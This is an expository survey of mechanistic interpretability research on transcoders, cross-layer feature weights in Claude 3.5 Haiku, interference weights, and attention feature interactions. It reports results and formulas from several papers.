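Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, reduced the reconstruction error with a small change. Only a few transcoder features are active on a given token, so in the neighborhood of any one input the transcoder can only respond along a few directions. A real MLP responds along many. They added a matrix that takes the input straight to the output:

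$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity without a penalty term. The skip matrix can represent the linear part of what the MLP does.

The table gives their results for 32 active features. In the fuzzing test, one language model writes a description of a feature from examples, and a language model then judges whether highlighted words in other texts fit the description. The loss columns show how much the model's loss rises with the replacement in place. Dashes mark unreported combinations.

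| Model | Fuzzing: autoencoder | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Loss: autoencoder | Loss: transcoder | Loss: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

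The automated scores favor transcoders much more clearly than the hand ratings of 50 features do. But on Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder raised the loss more than the autoencoder did, and the gap was wider with 64 active features (1.46 against 0.79 percent). The earlier finding that transcoders are no less faithful than autoencoders therefore doesn't hold everywhere. With a skip connection, the transcoder raised the loss less than the autoencoder in every model tested, which is why *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used skip transcoders as its main architecture.

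Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for circuit analysis because of their lower error, but they did not analyze any circuits. The algebra stays manageable because the skip matrix is linear. An earlier feature now also reaches a later one through the skip matrix of each layer in between, and one such layer adds $e_i^\top W_{\text{skip}}\, d_j$ to the virtual weight, again up to normalization. However, part of the MLP's computation moves into the skip matrix, which is dense and not made of features. Nobody has interpreted this matrix, and Paulo and colleagues left that for future research.

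### Does the transcoder compute what the MLP computes?

A transcoder with low error gives nearly the same output as the MLP, but it could compute that output differently, in which case its virtual weights would describe the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025) built a small example of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he describes as very preliminary.

The layer to be imitated takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. Trained on random sparse inputs, a transcoder finds the right solution, with one feature for the positive and one for the negative side of each coordinate. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Call this input $p$. The transcoder now had an additional feature of the form

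$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b),$$

where $\lambda$ is now a scale factor. It responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because one active feature is cheaper than three. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature taken alone gives the correct output for $p$. If the first coordinate drops to 0.5, it lowers all three outputs to 0.5, whereas the real layer would lower only the first. Its encoder and decoder vectors thus connect coordinates that have nothing to do with each other in the original.

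Errors of this kind show up in the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, and the spurious feature disappeared. He doesn't expect or want a perfect match in real models, because superposition should add small stray entries to the MLP's Jacobian.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made this comparison on language models, using 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would mean they are proportional.

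Nearly all of this agreement came from features that copy a single neuron, with encoder and decoder vectors both close to that neuron's own. These "neuron features" alone gave the same 0.3, while all the others gave about 0.05. Neuron features are a small part of most transcoders, but they activate far more often than the rest and account for more than half of all activations in late layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random seeds and counted the features that appeared both times. Transcoders with 32,000 features shared about 9,800, more than three-quarters of them neuron features. Transcoders with a million features still shared only about 22,000. With one of the two training methods, the features that did not match a neuron had often stayed close to their random starting directions, but with the other, most of the active ones had moved. If two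 features don't reappear when the transcoder is retrained, it is hard to regard the virtual weight between them as a fact about the language model.

They then tried a method without transcoders, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and training one linear map to correct the output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, even though its reconstruction error was higher. Some of the reconstruction accuracy that transcoders are trained for evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

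These were gated neurons, which have two read vectors each. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a strongly active gated neuron behaves roughly as if it had a single read vector, which is the sum of the two when its activation is positive and their difference when it is negative. If the neuron is treated as two features, one for each sign of its activation, it has ordinary virtual weights, at least for strong activations.

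Barez and colleagues still describe transcoders as essential for analyzing MLP layers. The new results make that doubtful for late layers, but they concern how a layer responds to small changes, and a feature that fails that test could still predict the effect of a large intervention. If superposition blurs the Jacobian, as Olah expects, nobody knows what similarity a faithful transcoder would reach. GPT-2 Small, where Dunefsky and colleagues did their case studies, was also not among the 13.

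Transcoders also separate things that neurons mix. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detect it, then checked the text that activates each most. That text matched the phrase for 75.6 percent of the features and almost none of the neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features that responded only to red. The researchers are unsure whether the model represents such features or the transcoder only makes them convenient to read.

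## Model-wide feature weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When a signal has to last through many layers, single-layer transcoders tend to find almost the same feature in each of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With one transcoder per layer, the explanation contained a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. One likely cause is normalization. In many models the stream vector gets longer from layer to layer, so normalization shrinks older signals more and more, and the model has to amplify any that later layers still use.

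Ameisen and colleagues therefore used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, and tried to interpret the weights between these features across a whole model. They studied a small research model with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The clearest examples of interpretable weights come from Haiku, while most of the evidence on interference comes from the smaller model.

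### Features that write to many layers

A cross-layer feature reads the stream at one layer, like any transcoder feature. But it has a separate decoder vector for its own layer's MLP and for every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features in that layer are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell),$$

where JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and turns the rest into zero. The transcoder approximates each MLP's output with contributions from its own layer and all earlier ones:

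$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^k .$$

Ameisen and colleagues trained all layers of the transcoder together, with one penalty for errors in the MLP outputs and another for active features. The table describes the largest transcoder for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
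| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the transcoder replaced all its MLPs, the 18-layer model still predicted the same next token on half of the test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

To find the virtual weight between two features, take a source $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$. By the time the target reads the stream, the MLPs of all layers before $\ell_t$ have written to it, and the source has contributed to each of them from its own layer onwards. What it writes to layer $\ell_t$ and beyond comes too late. If $d_s^\ell$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector, the virtual weight is

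$$V_{ts} = e_t^\top \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^\ell ,$$

up to the normalization divisor at the target.

Suppose a source in layer 3 writes $(1, 0)$ to layer 3, $(0.5, 0.5)$ to layer 4 and $(-1, 0)$ to layer 5. A target in layer 5 that reads the first coordinate has a virtual weight of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ from this source. A target in layer 6 that reads the same coordinate has a weight of only 0.5, because the $-1$ written to layer 5 cancels part of the earlier signal.

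A virtual weight between cross-layer features, unlike one between two neurons, includes some of what the intermediate layers do with the signal, because the later decoder vectors approximate how later MLPs respond. This shortens explanations. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders.

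But the weights are also further removed from the original model. With one transcoder per layer, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder hides these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the model does work this way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents its mechanism.

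### Large weights between features that never meet

The 30 million features in Haiku form up to 450 trillion pairs, all connected through a stream with far fewer dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues first looked at the raw weights of one feature in the 18-layer model. This feature makes the model name a game. A few of its strongest connections made sense, such as those to another feature for naming games and to one for Ultimate frisbee. Many others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

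To see how common this is, they sampled 1,000 features involved in addition from the 18-layer model, spread evenly across its layers. They computed every virtual weight into and out of these features and checked whether the two features each weight connects were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. Most weights were small, and most of the small ones were unused. In many size ranges, fewer than 10 percent of weights connected features that ever fired on the same token. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later described this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original analysis draws its conclusion only for the 18-layer model.

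It is not very surprising that the small weights go unused, because features fire so rarely. In a transcoder with 10 million features and 88 active per token, the average feature fires on about 1,300 of 150 million tokens. Two such features, if independent, would have only about a 1 percent chance of firing together anywhere in the sample. The large positive weights are better evidence of interference, because each pushes its target towards firing whenever the source is active. Ameisen and colleagues still call the result only suggestive, because the sample may have missed the rare tokens on which a connection matters.

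Negative weights may appear unused for a different reason. A source that strongly inhibits its target can prevent the two from ever being active together, and in that case the weight does affect the target.

### Weighting connections by how often the model uses them

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference with the two attribution measures that Olah and colleagues later tested on their toy model. Both multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features fire. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

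$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ts} = V_{ts}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the source's average direct contribution to the target over all tokens, with a contribution of zero wherever the target is off. Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed such averages for single-layer transcoders.

Because features are often polysemantic when they are only weakly active, Ameisen and colleagues preferred to give more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

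$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ts} = V_{ts}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} .$$

The fraction is the average activation of the source, weighted by the activation of the target.

In an invented example, a feature for naming games is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 9 on five of them and 1 on the other five. It has five sources.

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA × 1,000 | TWERA |
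|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax forms | 0.9 | At 4 on 20 tokens, never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| Legal warnings | −0.8 | At 6 on 100 tokens, never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| Weekdays | 0.4 | At 4 on the five weak tokens | 8 | 0.16 |
| Chess | 0.3 | At 4 on the five strong tokens | 6 | 1.08 |
| English prose | 0.05 | At 10 on all 1,000 tokens | 5 | 0.5 |

The tax-form feature has the largest virtual weight, but it drops out of both the ERA and TWERA rankings because it never activates together with the target feature. The chess feature ranks first by TWERA, though its weight is only a third as large. ERA ranks the weekday feature above the chess feature, even though the weekday feature co-occurs only with weak activations of the target.

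When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the real game feature by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable. The other game-naming feature and the Ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top, and many unrelated features disappeared. They took this as a sign that the virtual weights contain useful information despite the interference.

That conclusion may overstate the role of the weights. Features that fire together tend to concern the same subject, so a ranking by coactivation alone might look about as sensible. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, as with English prose in the table. They acknowledged that the correction does much more than remove large interference weights, since it also changes which connections seem important.

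Both measures also miss inhibition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied why Haiku names a sport for the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to guess one for the unknown "Michael Batkin". They found that features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. If the suppression always succeeds, the two kinds of feature never fire together, and ERA and TWERA give their connection a value of zero. Neither measure can show whether the weight from legal warnings in the table is interference or the only thing that keeps the model from naming games in contracts.

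Both measures also leave out connections through attention heads, since they cover only the direct path within one position. Researchers could calculate a separate set of fixed weights for every head, but to use them they would need to know when each head attends to which position. These weights would still omit paths that run through several heads in sequence.

### The addition features

Restricting the analysis to a single task is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. They could then plot the sums that activate each feature on a 100-by-100 grid, so they didn't have to guess its meaning from samples of text. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable.

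Some features detect one of the numbers being added, or only its last digit or rough size. They feed into features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These feed into features for properties of the sum. For example, features that make the model output a number ending in 5 receive input from the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. In parallel, less precise features estimate the size of the sum. Almost no feature represents the full sum until the last layers.

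The table-like features are necessary because a feature only adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. Suppose a feature received its input directly from features for the two numbers. Its input would have the form $f(a) + g(b)$, so that

$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)].$$

If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature then also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A general feature for "the sum is 5" therefore cannot be computed from the separate numbers in a single step.

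Experiments on the prompt "36+59" supported this account. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. The pathway for the sum's approximate size was mostly unaffected. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6, so the interventions do not swap digits as cleanly as the first result suggests.

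Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses the same features outside arithmetic prompts. The "6 + 9" feature also fires in academic citations, for example before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", Haiku predicted 1998. Nothing in the citation looks like a sum, so this is good evidence for connections that hold across contexts.

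Addition is an unusually favorable case because labelling mistakes are easier to notice than they are for features that concern, say, refusals. When Ameisen and colleagues had only samples of text to go by, they made many such mistakes. For example, they took the "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. The restriction also doesn't remove all useless pairs. The "6 + 9" feature and a feature for sums ending in 3 can both pass it, though no problem should activate both.

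A few of the model-wide connections outside arithmetic made sense. For example, the virtual weights into Haiku's features for harmful requests came from features for specific categories of harm. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections difficult to understand.

### One prompt at a time

Most of *Circuit Tracing* therefore concerns attribution graphs, which explain a single output on a single prompt. Olah and colleagues later wrote that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' circuits, the value of an edge is the source's activation times a weight. This weight combines the virtual weight with all routes through attention heads, using the attention patterns and normalization divisors recorded on that prompt. An inactive source contributes nothing, and only a hundred or so features are active at each position,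 so nearly all of the trillions of weights are excluded without the need for coactivation statistics. Interference between features that are active on the prompt remains in the graph, as it should, because it affects the output.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues pruned their graphs to about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The pruned graphs explained about 20 percent less of the behavior.

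A graph cannot show whether a mechanism also operates on other prompts. It also leaves out inactive features, even when we need to explain why they are inactive. To find the "can't answer" features, the researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

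The interventions used to check these graphs provide little independent evidence for single virtual weights. When a source feature is changed and the attention patterns are held fixed, the algebra almost entirely determines how much the input to its direct targets changes. The interventions instead test whether the change in a target then affects other features and the output. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. In a separate test, the responses of the replacement and original models were similar one layer after a disturbance, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

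Ameisen and colleagues still regard connections that are valid on every input as the ultimate goal and say that their graphs fall short of it. Tools for open models also work one prompt at a time. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models with pre-trained transcoders and lets users test the graphs by changing feature activations. Training new cross-layer transcoders is feasible for smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 GPU.

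### Feature pairs that direct attention

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they sometimes leave out the most interesting part of a computation. For example, Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer to the "B" in the question but does not show why the model attended to that option rather than the others.

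Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap by expanding the attention scores into features. Suppose the stream at the attending position is a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the attended position is a sum of vectors $v_j$ with activations $b_j$. Leaving aside biases, normalization and reconstruction errors, a head's score is

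$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right).$$

The term in brackets is a fixed weight for a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. A positive weight means the head attends more when both features are present. In models with rotary position embeddings, the weight also depends on the distance between the two positions.

If 200 features are active at each of two positions, a single head has 40,000 terms for those positions, one for each pair of features. Kamath and colleagues list the largest terms on a given prompt instead of tabulating the weights for the whole model.

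They also had to find out which heads carry each edge of a graph. The number of routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The disadvantage is that connections through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

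For the question about the war, the important attention heads responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. These heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the features on option B and adding them to another option shifted Haiku's answer.

Another example involves two sets of heads that check whether a statement is plausible. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention scores of what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads. The effects reverse for a red banana. Injecting a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Even without a prompt, the weights between features through $W_{QK}$ and the eigenvalues of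 the matrix itself tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads.

These weights explain attention scores but not attention patterns. Positions compete through the softmax, so a head may attend to one position mainly because something lowers its scores for the others, and the researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Other heads can also compensate for an intervention. In a test on a repeated name, the researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

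Others have examined feature pairs in open models. The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* uses a public autoencoder with about 16,000 features to study attention in one middle layer of Gemma 2. Even this small set has more than 250 million query-key pairs for each head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the subspaces of a head's queries and keys that encode a chosen feature, such as a word's category. Because an attention score is linear in the query, the method can also measure how much of the score the known features don't explain.

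## A one-layer language model rewritten as 331 million virtual weights

Ameisen and colleagues suspected that many large virtual weights in their 18-layer model were interference, but the model's ten million features have too many weights between them to test one by one. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson chose a one-layer transformer small enough for such tests. They wrote out every virtual weight and estimated how much each one changes the model's predictions. For a sample of the weights, they also measured whether the change improves the predictions.

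### Six families of weights

The transformer has one attention layer with four heads, followed by one MLP layer with 1,024 ReLU neurons. Its residual stream is 256 dimensions wide, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has about 2.9 million parameters and was trained on 98 million tokens of documents labelled as English or computer code. It has no normalization and no biases, so its virtual weights are exact.

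To avoid working with polysemantic neurons, Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP. They also computed the transcoder's error at every token and added the error's effect to the logits, so the rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original.

The model marks a token's position by adding a fixed vector to its embedding. Turner and colleagues treat the 1,024 positions as separate inputs alongside the 4,096 tokens, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. One token and one position are active at each place in a text. In the table, $W_E$ holds the vectors for both tokens and positions.

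| Connection | Product | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logits | $W_U W_E$ | 5,120 × 4,096 = 20,971,520 |
| Input to features | $W_{\text{enc}} W_E$ | 5,120 × 4,096 = 20,971,520 |
| Features to logits | $W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |
| Input to logits through a head | $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83,886,080 |
| Input to features through a head | $W_{\text{enc}} W^h_{OV} W_E$ | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83,886,080 |
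| Input to input, for attention scores | $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$ | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 = 104,857,600 |
| Total | | 331,350,016 |

Only the attention patterns and the set of active features vary from text to text.

The model has about 115 times as many virtual weights as original parameters. But they all come from the embeddings, the heads and the transcoder, which together hold only about 4.7 million numbers. Training therefore could not set each virtual weight independently, so some interference was to be expected.

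### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score weights on two scales. Effectiveness is how much the model's predictions would change without the weight, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss would rise without it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Helpfulness implements the loss-based definition of interference that Olah and colleagues proposed.

For effectiveness, Turner and colleagues start from the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its unit is the nat, the same as for the loss. They approximate the divergence between the predictions with and without the weight by

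$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit at one position in the text, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability $p$. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged.

A weight $w$ that leads straight to a logit changes only that logit, by $s w$, where $s$ is the activation of the source. The formula then becomes

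$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

with $p$ for the probability of the target token alone. If the source is a token, the direct weight has $s = 1$ wherever that token is the current one and $s = 0$ elsewhere.

The loss change for such a weight also has a simple form. Let $y$ be 1 if the target really is the next token and 0 if it is not. Removing the weight raises the loss at that position by

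$$\log\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,y,$$

and helpfulness is the average of this quantity over the text.

Suppose $w = 2$ and the source is active with $s = 1$. The table compares a likely target with an unlikely one at a single position.

| | Likely target, $p = 0.3$ | Unlikely target, $p = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.42 | 0.00002 |
| Rise in loss without the weight, if the target comes next | 1.70 | 2.00 |
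| Rise in loss without the weight, if another token comes next | −0.30 | −0.000009 |

The two weights are equally large, but one is about 21,000 times as effective as the other, because raising the logit of a token with almost no probability hardly changes the predictions. The approximation is rough for a weight of this size (the exact divergence for the likely target is 0.30), but the error matters little in a ranking that covers many orders of magnitude.

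The table also shows why the sign of helpfulness is hard to measure. The weight to the likely target helps when that target comes next and does harm when it does not, and it breaks even if the target follows 15 percent of the time. If the target follows 30 percent of the time, as the model predicts, the average is $0.3 \times 1.70 - 0.7 \times 0.30 = 0.30$. This equals the exact divergence, which is no coincidence. If $D$ is the exact divergence at a position, some algebra gives

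$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}[D] + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(y-p)\big].$$

A divergence is never negative, so a weight to a logit can be harmful only if the last term is negative. The average $\mathbb{E}[s(y-p)]$ is the slope that training follows, and its sign gives the direction in which a small change to $w$, with all other weights fixed, would lower the loss. If training could adjust every virtual weight separately, it would continue until all these averages were zero, and no weight to the logits would then be harmful. A harmful weight is therefore one that training would have made smaller if it could have changed that weight alone and had run for long enough.

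The effect of weights that lead to features is harder to measure. Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 1, and an active source with a weight of −2 lowers that input from 2.5 to 0.5. The feature stays off, so the coactivation-weighted measures ERA and TWERA don't count the connection's effect. Turner and colleagues instead recompute the feature's activation without the source's contribution. The feature would then fire, so they count the source as having switched it off. They then trace how this change in activation affects the logits.

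A weight in the attention family changes one attention score, which moves attention towards or away from a position. Its effectiveness depends on how much the information at that position differs from the average of what the head copies. If all positions contributed the same information, moving attention between them would have no effect. The formula for this family makes several simplifications, such as treating repeated occurrences of a token in the same text as independent.

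Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every weight from one pass over 537 million tokens. Computing helpfulness takes little compute for the three families that lead to the logits but a lot for the other three. Establishing its sign also takes a lot of data, because the average is usually close to zero. The researchers measured helpfulness for the weights in their worked examples and for random samples, using a billion tokens for each sample.

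### A large weight to a token that never follows

The training data includes academic titles in capital letters, one of which contains "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After reading "ACETYLCHOL" and "IN", the model has to predict "E". Three paths contribute to the logits. The direct path from the current token and position contributes most to "Mrs", the path through attention to "ely", and the path through the MLP to "ATION". But "E" is the only continuation to which all three contribute fairly strongly.

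The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", even though Turner and colleagues found that "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. In the formula above, $y$ is therefore always zero, so any positive weight makes the loss worse at every occurrence of "IN". The harm is slight because other paths lower the logit of "utions" enough to make it very improbable. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

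Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top tokens are capital-letter strings that can be pronounced after "IN". Sorting by helpfulness gives largely the same top few tokens.

Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. The case is convincing partly because both ends of the connection are tokens, with no transcoder involved, so a badly chosen feature can't be to blame. But the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and more training might have reduced the weight. Incomplete training would explain why the weight survived, since training does little to lower a token's probability when it is already so low. It wouldn't explain why a useless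 weight became larger than every useful one from the same token. The best explanation for its size is that "IN" and "utions" share dimensions of the residual stream with other tokens whose connections the model needs.

Across all the weights from "IN", size had little to do with helpfulness. The median weight was about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness was one ten-thousandth of the highest. As effectiveness increased, the weights split into a helpful and a harmful branch, and the helpful branch extended further.

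### When the largest weights are the right ones

The raw weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text are already easy to interpret. Its largest weights raise the logits of the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights lower the logits of fragments such as "European" and "fran". These large weights are very helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness changes almost nothing.

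Another feature activates on the ends of words in French and other European languages, and its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. But some of the feature's most harmful weights still rank high, mixed in with helpful ones, because effectiveness measures only how much a weight matters, not whether it helps.

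Turner and colleagues then used the scores to work out what activates a feature. The feature fires strongly on newlines in blocks of declarations, the lists of variables and functions common in Java and similar programming languages. It also fires weakly on some other whitespace. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, though one would expect a large one, and the other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights.

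The position weights are misleading because each position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues plotted one against the other for every position in 271 texts and found a slope of −0.993. The sum of the two contributions is roughly constant, at most about 30 percent of the amount required for the feature to fire.

The direct weights from the newline and whitespace tokens are the most important by both effectiveness and helpfulness. In code, newlines and other whitespace both attend to tokens such as "public" and ");", so attention gives the feature about the same input in either case. Negative direct weights then reduce that input if the current token is a space or a tab, but not if it is a newline. Attention thus detects the declarations, and the negative weights restrict the feature mostly to newlines. A search for only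 large positive weights would have missed this mechanism.

### The whole population

To see whether the examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights from all six families, sampling more heavily at the extremes of effectiveness. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, but effectiveness separated them better. Ineffective weights made almost no difference to the loss, moderately effective ones could help or harm, and the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight in the sample was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

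Turner and colleagues find this unsurprising, since training should get the most consequential weights right. For weights to the logits, the algebra also supports this, because helpfulness has two terms and effectiveness approximates one of them. A very effective weight can be harmful only if the model's estimate of how often the weight's target occurs is badly wrong, and training should correct such a consequential mistake early.

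A second sample, of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, gives a rough estimate of how many weights help. On average, 47.6 percent lowered the loss, 12.7 percent had no effect, and about 40 percent raised it. The helpful share is still in the tens of percent if one counts only weights whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

Many of these helpful weights may help by accident. If two tokens never occur in sequence, any negative weight between them is helpful because it lowers the probability of something that never happens, and any positive weight is harmful. If interference gave such weights random signs, about half would count as helpful by chance. Among the sampled weights with any effect, 55 percent were helpful, which is close to an even split.

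Helpful and harmful weights differ much more in total effect than in number. The separate effects of the helpful weights in the sample add up to a reduction in loss 13 times as large as the increase from the harmful ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 percent of all weights (about 8 million) provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6 percent (about 45 million) provide 99 percent.

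These percentages are uncertain, because 2.43 percent of the sample is fewer than 200 weights. The sample contains only about one in every 43,000 weights, so it probably misses the model's few most helpful ones. If those contribute a lot, the true distribution is even more concentrated.

### Pruning the rewritten model

Because every weight has an effectiveness value, Turner and colleagues could remove weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measure the remaining model's loss on text it had not seen. The intact model's loss on this text is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing all tokens with equal probability, an improvement of 4.94 nats.

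| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.00015 | 0.003% |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 | 0.2% |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 | 1.4% |

Removing 70 percent of the weights therefore makes the model's predictions almost no worse, and removing 85 percent makes them only slightly worse. With only 1 percent kept, the rewritten model would have about as many weights as the original has parameters, but its predictions were much worse. Removing the smallest weights first worked far less well at every level. The only exception was negative weights from features to logits, where removing by size was not clearly worse.

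This differs from ordinary pruning, which deletes parameters to make a model smaller. A virtual weight comes from multiplying several matrices, so no change to the original parameters would delete one virtual weight without changing others. The goal here is a shorter description of what the model does, but 50 million virtual weights is a much longer description than the model's 2.9 million parameters.

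### Better filters and better bases

Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering alone will not produce a sparse description of this model. They suspect that other ways of scoring weights would not do much better, and that the obstacle is the basis, the set of tokens, positions and features between which they compute the weights.

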